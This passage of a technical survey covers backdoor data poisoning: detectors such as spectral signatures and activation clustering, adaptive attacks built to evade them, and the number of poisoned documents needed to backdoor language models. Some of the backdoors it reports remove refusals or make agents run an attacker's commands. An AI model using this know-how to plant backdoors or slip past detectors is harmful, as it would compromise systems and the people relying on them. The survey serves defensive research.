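3. Find the top singular direction $v$, along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each sample the outlier score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
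6. Do this for every class, then retrain from scratch.

For example, a class might contain ten images whose representations have only two coordinates. Eight are clean and lie at (±1, 0), (±2, 0), (±3, 0) and (±4, 0). Two are poisoned and lie at (−1, 10) and (1, 10). The average is (0, 2), so after centring the clean images have height −2 and the poisoned ones height 8. The variance is 6.2 horizontally and 16 vertically, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, so $v$ points straight up. Each clean image scores 4 and each poisoned one 64. A defender who expects at most two poisoned images removes three, which are the two poisoned images and one clean one.

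If the attacker lowers the poisoned images to height 5, the vertical variance falls to 4, below the horizontal variance, and $v$ becomes horizontal. The clean images at (±4, 0) then score 16 and the poisoned ones score 1, so the defender removes three clean images and keeps both poisoned ones.

The covariance of the class shows why this happens. With class poisoning ratio $\beta$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the poisoned and clean averages,

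$$\Sigma = (1-\beta)\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \beta\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \beta(1-\beta)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term is the variance that the attack adds. In the first example, it adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16 to the vertical variance. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, the poisoned images would have to lie about 27 units away, instead of 10, before $v$ pointed at them. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works whenever $\|\Delta\|^2 \geq 6\sigma^2/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Under this condition, poisoned samples must lie further from the clean ones as they become rarer.

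In the original experiments, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. Of the 16 runs in their main results, nine had no poisoned images left after one round of removal. The worst run still had 57 of its 250, but it also had the weakest backdoor, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.2%. After retraining, the ASR in every run was within a percentage point of a clean network's. Guo and colleagues also note that images with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, separate poorly from clean ones.

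The method needs no clean data, but it needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. It removes images from every class because the defender doesn't know the target. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, record the activations of the last hidden layer, group them by class and compress them to ten numbers per sample. They then run k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into groups around a chosen number of centres, with two centres for each class. It produces two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the class, so the defender must still decide whether one of them is suspicious. The paper proposes three tests:

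- Relative size: clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while a class with 15% poisoned samples typically split 85/15.
- Silhouette score, a measure of how well two clusters fit the points: clean classes scored up to 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so the ranges overlap.
- Exclusionary reclassification: the defender trains a new model without the suspect group and asks it to classify that group. Clean samples mostly get their own label back, and mislabelled ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

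Chen and colleagues found reclassification the most reliable method, but it depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels. A poisoned image of a bird correctly labelled "bird" would probably be classified as a bird and pass the check.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when it was run on raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text. The method did not require clean data. But every attack used wrong labels and poisoned about a tenth of the target class or more, and no attacker tried to evade the method. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way to evade it, but called for further work.

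### Attacks that weaken the separation

Qi and colleagues found a way to evade statistical detectors without controlling training. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images but leaves their labels correct. Because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, the model must also use the rest of the image, and its representations of poisoned images stay closer to those of ordinary ones. The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker makes the trigger fainter in the training data than at test time, as in earlier attacks, and varies it from image to image.

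The test used CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, a poisoning ratio of 0.3%. Two of the four detectors, SPECTRE and SCAn, were newer. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first estimating and scaling out a class's normal variation. SCAn tests whether a class contains two groups after accounting for variation that all classes share. Each table cell gives the percentage of poisoned samples removed, then the percentage of clean samples removed.

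| Detector | Patch | Blended pattern | Sample-specific trigger | Adaptive blended | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 / 4.2 | 53.8 / 4.4 | 63.5 / 4.3 | 13.3 / 4.5 | 10.0 / 4.5 |
| Activation clustering | 100 / 7.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 3.5 | 0 / 0 | 91.8 / 0.9 | 0 / 1.2 | 0 / 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 / 0.2 | 96.4 / 0.2 | 100 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.5 |

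Activation clustering missed the ordinary blended and sample-specific triggers completely, so at this poisoning ratio those attacks evaded it without being designed to. SPECTRE handled all the ordinary attacks and failed only against the adaptive ones. In models retrained on data that SPECTRE had cleaned, the adaptive blended attack still had a success rate of 69.0% and the adaptive patch attack 94.8%.

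Evading detectors makes the attack less effective. The blended attack's ASR without any defence dropped from 89.0% to 76.5%. SPECTRE still removed 45% of the poisoned samples when there were only 50 correctly labelled extra samples. It removed none when there were 450, but the ASR fell to 56.5%. The attack also became much easier to detect as the number of mislabelled samples approached 1,000, and a human inspector could still find the 150 wrong labels.

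Even then, poisoned and clean samples differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues fit the best dividing plane using their knowledge of which samples were poisoned. Latent separability seems to be a common side effect of backdoor training that an attacker can reduce, with some trade-off.

### Can a detector tell a trigger from a feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisoned samples are outliers at all. Guarantees in robust statistics depend on knowing something about how the genuine data are distributed, and nobody has such a description for photographs. An attacker can also use something natural as a trigger. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto correctly labelled cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the resulting model was more likely to answer "cat" when a person or object in another picture wore a hat. Genuine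 data also contain triggers that nobody planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". They conclude that no detector can separate triggers from ordinary features unless its designer assumes something about the data or the attack.

Latent separability is one such assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues propose another, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on unseen examples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ examples that have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the example's label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

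$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If $p$ training samples contain the trigger and each test model trains on a share $\rho$ of the data, the assumption is that, for some margin $\delta > 0$,

$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\rho p) \geq s_\phi(\rho p) + \delta$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs in $p$ samples. Their defence of it is neat. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to flag the attacker's choice ahead of it.

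To estimate strengths on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models for each of eight attack settings, mostly on random halves of the data, and searched for the group of samples that most reinforced one another. They then removed the top-scoring 10% of samples, or 20% in one setting. Removal raised accuracy on triggered images from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The method needs no clean data, but few defenders can train 100,000 models to check one dataset.

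The paper's results show a gap in its argument. An effective trigger must be strong at some point between zero and $p$ samples, but not necessarily at $\rho p$, where the method measures it. When 5% of the data was poisoned, half the dataset already contained enough triggered samples to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate then ranked a random poisoned sample above a random clean one only 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99%. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which samples were poisoned, but a real defender wouldn't know that.

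A detector that removes the strongest feature may also remove a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where a single extra picture helps the model a lot. Removing that feature may delete the pictures from which the model learns the breed.

The impossibility claim rules out only detectors that work without assumptions, and it doesn't measure how often a reasonable assumption fails. A rival method, which assumes that poisoned samples don't help a model classify clean ones, left models more accurate on triggered images in six of the eight settings. A defender may also know things that aren't in the images, such as who uploaded them.

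*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) provides some independent support for the claim about natural triggers. It reports a test of activation clustering on images with triggers that the paper's detectors had found in models nobody had attacked. Silhouette scores for image sets with and without these triggers overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones.

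### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors mostly use extra information that the 2018 methods did not. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 verified clean images per class. For each suspect image, it combines the representations of the clean images in that class to match the suspect image's representation as closely as possible, then subtracts the result. This should remove most of the ordinary differences between birds and leave the shift caused by the trigger, which should point in the same direction in every poisoned image. SCR looks for a class where this shared shift is unusually large and flags the images that lie far along it.

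Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors on up to twelve attacks, all of which used digitally added triggers. The table shows four of the nine detectors, giving the average percentage of poisoned samples each caught, followed by the average percentage of clean samples it flagged. FLARE examines all the model's hidden layers. Confusion Training deliberately mislabels clean samples during training, so that the model struggles to fit clean data but still fits the poisoned samples.

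| Detector | Clean images per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | None, but told the target class and number of poisoned samples | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| FLARE | None | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
| Confusion Training | 30 | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| SCR | 30 | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |

SCR also caught at least 98.6% of the samples in Qi and colleagues' adaptive blended attack on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack used 500 mislabelled images instead of 150, and Qi and colleagues had already found that larger numbers are easier to detect. In every test, poisoned images made up roughly a tenth or more of the target class, whereas the Narcissus attack needed only 0.5% of it. SCR also assumes a single target class. Yang and colleagues' main results are for attackers who didn't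 know about SCR, but an appendix includes a test of an attack designed against it.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer verified images: 20 clean ones and two confirmed poisoned ones for all of CIFAR-10. It compares every other image with these 22, using a network trained on a different dataset, and removes those more similar to the poisoned pair than to the clean images. It doesn't use the backdoored model, so it doesn't depend on latent separability. Its results are more modest. With 10% of the target class poisoned and all labels correct, SAGE cut the ASR of Narcissus from 91% to 13%. Activation clustering cut it to 4% but lost more clean accuracy. Against three versions of an attack that picks the most useful images to poison, SAGE cut the ASR from 90–94% to 27–46%, while activation clustering barely changed it. Han and colleagues discuss how an attacker could make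 poisoned images less similar to the confirmed pair, but none of the seven attacks in their results does this.

Verified clean images are hard to get. Han and colleagues cite the Meta-Sift study, in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of correctly labelled poisoned images. If a defender picks 30 reference images from a class where 10% are poisoned in this way, and has such annotators vet them, the chance that at least one poisoned image gets through is about 93%. Meta-Sift also found that five detectors of this kind failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean images were poisoned.

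*RPP* (2026) offers a certified detector, one with a mathematical guarantee, for datasets with equal or unequal class sizes. If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, any such guarantee must depend on assumptions about the data or the attack.

There is less evidence for text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code. Every attack it tested reached an ASR of 100%, even at a poisoning ratio of 1%. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both examine the data one label at a time. That suits a film-review classifier, but a chatbot's training text has no such labels, so a defender would first have to decide which samples to compare.

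### False positives when poisoned samples are rare

A false-positive rate of 2% sounds small, but it applies to nearly the whole dataset. If the poisoning ratio is $\alpha$, the detection rate $T$ and the false-positive rate $F$, the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha T}{\alpha T + (1-\alpha)F}$$

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, SCR had an average detection rate of 99.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.96%. Its false-positive rate on Tiny ImageNet was 0.23%.

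| Poisoned images | Clean images flagged at 1.96% | Precision | Clean images flagged at 0.23% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 970 | 34% | 114 | 81% |
| 50 | 979 | 4.8% | 115 | 30% |
| 25 | 980 | 2.5% | 115 | 18% |

At the higher rate, with 50 poisoned images, about 95% of flagged images are clean. The table's figures also favor the detector, because they are based on the assumption that the detection rate stays the same as poisoned samples become rarer.

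The false positives may not be spread evenly across classes. SCR only flags images in classes that look suspicious, so if only the target class looks suspicious, all the false positives will be in that class. On Tiny ImageNet, 0.23% of the clean data is about 228 images. Each class has only 500, so SCR could delete nearly half of the clean images in one class. However, SCR flagged nothing when Yang and colleagues ran it on the three datasets without any poison, whereas spectral signatures remove a fixed number of images even from a clean dataset.

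How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged images. Deleting 1,029 of 50,000 images does little harm if pictures are plentiful, but is a greater loss if they are rare medical scans. The defender could also have a person inspect the flagged images. An inspector who recognises one poisoned image in ten would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 50 poisoned images in a random sample of 1,000. The chance rises to over 99% among the 1,029 flagged images, because they include almost all of the 50.

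## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

An attacker can also hide poisoned samples from inspectors and detectors by using very few of them. But the model has to learn the backdoor from those samples, so the attack needs some minimum number.

### Count and proportion

Ten poisoned documents are 1% of a set of 1,000 and 0.001% of a set of a million. The proportion matters to an inspector who reads a random sample. If the inspector reads $n$ documents from a set of $N$, of which $m$ are poisoned, they should expect to come across $nm/N$ poisoned documents. If the dataset grows tenfold while $n$ and $m$ stay the same, that number falls to a tenth.

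A model trains on every document, so all $m$ poisoned ones adjust its weights regardless of how much clean text there is. The clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it should do little to remove the attacker's rule, although millions of unrelated adjustments may weaken it. This suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the data. Researchers who poisoned language models nevertheless tended to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which is a lot of text to insert into someone else's dataset.

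### The 250-document experiments

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

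The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, as random tokens are, and the researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

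The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. The charts in Anthropic's account of the study show the weakest effect in the smallest model, where perplexity ended about 240 higher, compared with 400 to 500 higher in the two largest.

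The timing also suggests that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents the model has processed. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the gibberish began 20 to 25% of the way through training, after 100 to 125 of them. In the runs with 250, the three larger models began to produce it 45 to 60% of the way through, after roughly 110 to 150. The runs with 100 probably ended just before the backdoor would have formed.

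The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The shares below are that number divided by the size of each training set. The last column assumes the average document has 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 143,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 3.1 million |

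The larger training set therefore makes inspection about 20 times harder without making the attack any harder. However, the gibberish documents would be easy to recognise, and a program that discards improbable text could probably find them without a human reader. To get past such a program, an attacker would need poisoned documents that read like normal prose.

### A different behaviour and a different constant

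Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a saved checkpoint. They varied the poisoning ratio between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

However, when the researchers trained on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, the model needed about four batches to learn the switch reliably. (A batch is the group of samples that the training algorithm uses for one adjustment of the weights.) At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples rather than 250. The attack needed more poisoned samples when they made up a higher share of each batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments, so a hundred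 poisoned samples in one batch do less than the same hundred spread over many. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely changes as clean data are added, though it does change with the behaviour and with how the samples are spread.

The fine-tuning experiments give the clearest picture of how weak the effect of clean data is. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. An equation that they fitted to the results is

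$$ASR \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $m$ the number of poisoned samples. With 20 poisoned samples, it gives an ASR of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. With 40, it gives 85% and 84%. Put differently, a dataset a hundred times larger calls for only three or four more poisoned samples to reach the same ASR. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same results, so nobody should extrapolate this one to datasets of a billion.

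They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the language-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples were enough for an ASR above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The learning rate, which the customer can change and which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a larger effect than dataset size. Lowering it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

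Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In the Pythia model, the ASR fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three mixtures and drew no rule from them. In the Llama model, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples brought the ASR close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned samples had come before. An attacker whose samples all arrive early in training may therefore need more of them, or may fail altogether.

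The main experiments tested backdoors that produce gibberish, about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model. Anthropic's account leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also used at most 40 tokens per parameter, and only for their two smallest models, so they did not test small models trained on far more text than that.

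### What later studies found

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of language models whose developers planted harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining. The triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the versions with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. This extends the evidence to a larger model, but each trigger used 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. It is still unknown whether 250 would have been enough for the 24-billion-parameter model.

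In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour by training an agent to take an extra, harmful action when a trigger was present. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion, although the number needed was more than ten times higher than for switching GPT-3.5 Turbo's language. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the harder behaviour may not explain the whole difference. Chance also matters near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with ASRs between 23% and 99.7%.

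Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the proportion of poisoned examples does control how often a backdoor fires without its trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When they outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. The model learns the harmful action from the poisoned examples and learns when to refrain from the clean ones. If the poisoned share is too large, the backdoor often fires without the trigger, which is easy to notice.

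Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a comparable behaviour during pretraining instead. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that use a command line. Their poisoned documents read as ordinary technical prose, so they are less conspicuous than those in the gibberish attack. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a trigger that occurs naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, which favours the attacker. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent reached only 10.5%.

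At 0.1%, the attacker had to supply 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also tested levels as low as 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the 250 gibberish documents. At that level, the largest model's attack success rate was still above zero, but this is a much weaker result than the reliable success of the gibberish attack. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share of the training data. It does show that larger models learned the backdoor better from the same poisoned data.

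*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a result suggesting that the proportion of poisoned samples can matter more than the count. In its fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wanted the model to bring up Catholicism. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. A possible explanation is that every clean answer that doesn't mention a subject trains the model against a general habit of mentioning it, whereas almost no clean samples train it against a rule tied to a rare trigger. If so, the constant count applies to backdoors with distinctive triggers, and an attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs still has to add more poisoned samples as the clean data grows.

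The proportion also affects how much an attack damages ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the training text than backdoor attackers usually do and measured how much worse the models became on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power of the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

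$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Halder and colleagues prove that under ordinary smoothness conditions $a$ would be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. They planted no backdoor, so their results can't confirm or refute the figure of 250. But if an attacker needs the same number of poisoned samples as datasets grow, those samples make up a smaller share of the data and do less damage that a test on clean text could detect.

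### The minimum as a property of the training pipeline

The effect of the learning rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo shows that the number of samples an attack needs depends on more than the attacker's choices. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) base a defence on this in *Mithridates*. They treat the minimum poisoning ratio as a property of the whole training pipeline that an engineer can measure and raise. Their "resistance point" is, in practice, the ratio at which a backdoor reaches half its maximum success.

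An engineer doesn't know which attack to expect, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measure the resistance point with an artificial backdoor that is very easy to learn. Its trigger is a large patch covering 5% of the input. They argue that realistic attacks will need more poisoned samples. A bigger patch would be even easier to learn, but it can also fool an unpoisoned network, which would make the poisoning pointless.

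They tested the argument on CIFAR-10. The table shows the resistance point for each attack, first with settings chosen for accuracy alone and then with settings chosen for both accuracy and backdoor resistance. The image counts are based on the training set's 50,000 images.

| Attack | Ordinary settings | Resistant settings |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.006% (3 images) | 0.032% (16) |
| Narcissus, with correct labels | 0.018% (9) | 0.066% (33) |
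| Trigger whose target class depends on the image | 0.053% (27) | 0.143% (72) |
| Single pixel | 0.194% (97) | 0.588% (294) |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% (128) | 0.776% (388) |

As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue, every attack that was stealthier or more complex than the large patch needed more poisoned samples, but the increase varied widely. Shrinking the trigger to one pixel multiplied the number by about 32, while keeping the labels correct only tripled it. The threefold increase comes from Narcissus, which computes its trigger to resemble the target class, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had doubled the usual cap on how visible the trigger could be. The pattern that moves and changes size, imitating a physical object seen from different positions, needed the most samples of the five attacks. In face-recognition tests with real objects, the requirement rose to 15 to 25%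 of the data.

*RPP* reports a similar result. When it held the poisoning ratio fixed and made the triggers smaller, it was hard to keep a high attack success rate (ASR) with any of the attacks tested. An attacker can use fewer poisoned samples or a less visible trigger, but doing both at once is difficult.

The number of poisoned samples that the large patch needs is only an estimate of the minimum. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude triggers that an attacker designs using advance knowledge of the model, because they regard those as a separate threat. Such an attacker might need fewer samples than the audit predicts.

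Their percentages also need to be read with care, given Souly and colleagues' results. Suppose an engineer measures a resistance point of 0.006% on 50,000 images, which is three images, and then collects 450,000 more. An attacker would now need 30 images if the percentage stays constant, but three may still be enough if the count is what matters, so the engineer should repeat the measurement. The paper's own results give some support to using counts. For the large patch, the resistance point was 0.004% on ImageNet (51 of 1.28 million images) and 0.402% on a text dataset (10 of 2,490 examples). The percentages differ by a factor of 100, but the counts differ by only a factor of about five. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and networks are different.

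The resistant settings lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Raising the resistance point for the large patch about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered it by 42. The loss is also uneven across classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats, because a network that doesn't learn from a few poisoned images also learns less from a few genuine ones.

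### Getting the samples into a dataset

All these experiments begin with the poisoned samples already in the training data. Souly and colleagues inserted the documents themselves, and Hu and colleagues assume that their samples end up at random positions in the corpus. An outside attacker has to publish the samples somewhere, and a developer has to collect them and keep them after filtering.

Anthropic considers access to the training data the attacker's main difficulty, ahead of the number of documents. It notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. But the experiments on density suggest that if a long page ended up in one or two batches, it might teach the model less than the same text spread over 250 documents, because it would cause fewer separate adjustments.

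*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get poisoned samples into training data. The first uses image datasets that are only lists of web addresses, as many are. Whoever controls an address can change its content after someone compiles the list and before a developer downloads it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, an attacker could use this gap to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The second uses sites such as Wikipedia, where a malicious edit may enter a periodic snapshot before volunteers remove it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. The same share of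 the 260-billion-token training set would be about 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of the affected datasets and recommended inexpensive defences. A maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that developers can discard files altered since the hashes were published. This check also discards pictures that a website has only resized, and it doesn't catch content that was malicious from the start. Maintainers can also take snapshots at unpredictable times or wait long enough for volunteers to undo bad edits.

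Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also suggest limiting how much each contributor may supply. This is most useful when the engineer knows the resistance point, which is the amount of poisoned data an attack needs to succeed. A limit of 100 images per contributor achieves little if three are enough, but if an attack needs several hundred, the attacker has to create and maintain several accounts without attracting a moderator's attention.

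### Feasible attacks and observed attacks

The $60 figure is the price of placing content in a dataset, and doesn't include training a model on that content or showing that the resulting backdoor works in a product. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could get enough samples into a dataset, after which Souly and colleagues found that few samples can be enough. Neither result is evidence that anyone has combined these findings to backdoor a commercial model.

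Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They found that all the types of attack they considered could apply to real systems, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than a real one usually would. This criticism applies more to the hidden-trigger attack, which requires knowledge of the victim's network, than to the 250-document attack, which requires a way to add documents to the training data but no knowledge of the model.

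Attackers do try to corrupt the training data of working systems. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large-scale attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. This was data poisoning but not a backdoor attack, because the spammers were trying to change how the filter classified mail in general, without a secret trigger.

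In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no publicly reported backdoor attack on a production model. The developers of the Gaperon models planted backdoors with language-switching triggers during full-scale pretraining, but they did so deliberately and announced it. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for most crimes, because a backdoored model passes its ordinary tests and its owner may have no reason to investigate until someone uses the trigger.

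## How cameras and lighting distort a trigger

An attacker who has planted a backdoor still has to activate it. In most experiments so far, researchers edited the trigger into an image file. To fool a car or a face scanner on a door, an attacker has to put an object or a light in front of the camera, and the image the model receives then depends on the lighting, the viewing angle and the camera's software.

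### What trigger robustness means

Trigger robustness is the attack success rate (ASR) that an attacker can expect over a stated distribution of viewing conditions. If $V$ is that distribution and $ASR(v)$ is the success rate under one combination $v$ of distance, angle, lighting and so on, then

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}[ASR(v)]$$

The choice of distribution can greatly change the measured robustness. Suppose a trigger always works within 4 metres of the camera and never beyond. Its robustness is 100% at a door where visitors stand 1 to 4 metres from the camera, but 40% in a place where people appear equally often at every distance up to 10 metres.

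One photograph can't establish $R$. A trigger that works under only 5% of conditions still has a 5% chance of working in the first photograph, so the single Post-it photograph from Gu and colleagues is compatible with almost any rate. If 20 photographs under independently chosen conditions all succeeded, a rate below 86% would be hard to believe, because a trigger with such a rate would succeed in all 20 less than 5% of the time. Photographs from the same spot aren't independent, and neither are neighbouring video frames, which show nearly the same view. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), a study of natural objects as triggers, tested 11,800 video frames, but they came from at most 19 videos.

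A high ASR also needs comparing with how often the model gives the attacker's label when the trigger is absent. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tested a backdoored model that estimates people's ages. The model gave the attacker's label to fewer than 85% of triggered photographs, but still gave it to at least 40% when they hid the trigger completely. Someone who looked only at the ASR might have called this trigger robust to occlusion.

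Robustness to digital editing is a separate property that describes how well a trigger works after someone crops, resizes or recompresses a file that already contains it. Pasquini and Böhme found that recompressing triggered images changed the ASR on a face-recognition model by only about one percentage point. That result doesn't show whether the trigger would work when printed or seen in a dark corridor. Some triggers that tolerate editing can't be reproduced physically, such as a faint pattern covering the whole scene.

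### From the object to the model's input

If the trigger is a printed sticker, printing distorts it before the camera does. In *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that match images with text, ordinary laser printers produced stickers with uneven colour, blurred edges and slightly wrong dimensions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found large colour errors even in commercial 3D printing, and the errors varied from one print to the next.

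Lighting also changes a trigger's contrast. To prepare for real photographs, Athalye and colleagues simulated lighting that halved or doubled an object's brightness and printing errors that changed each colour's intensity by up to 30%. If lighting halves a faint pattern's contrast and printing cuts it by another 30%, a contrast of 16 brightness levels, a common limit for invisible triggers, falls to about 5.6 (16 × 0.5 × 0.7). Shadows and reflections are worse in one respect, because they can darken or wash out only part of a sticker.

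Distance removes detail. An object of width $S$ at distance $Z$ spans

$$w = \frac{fS}{Z}$$

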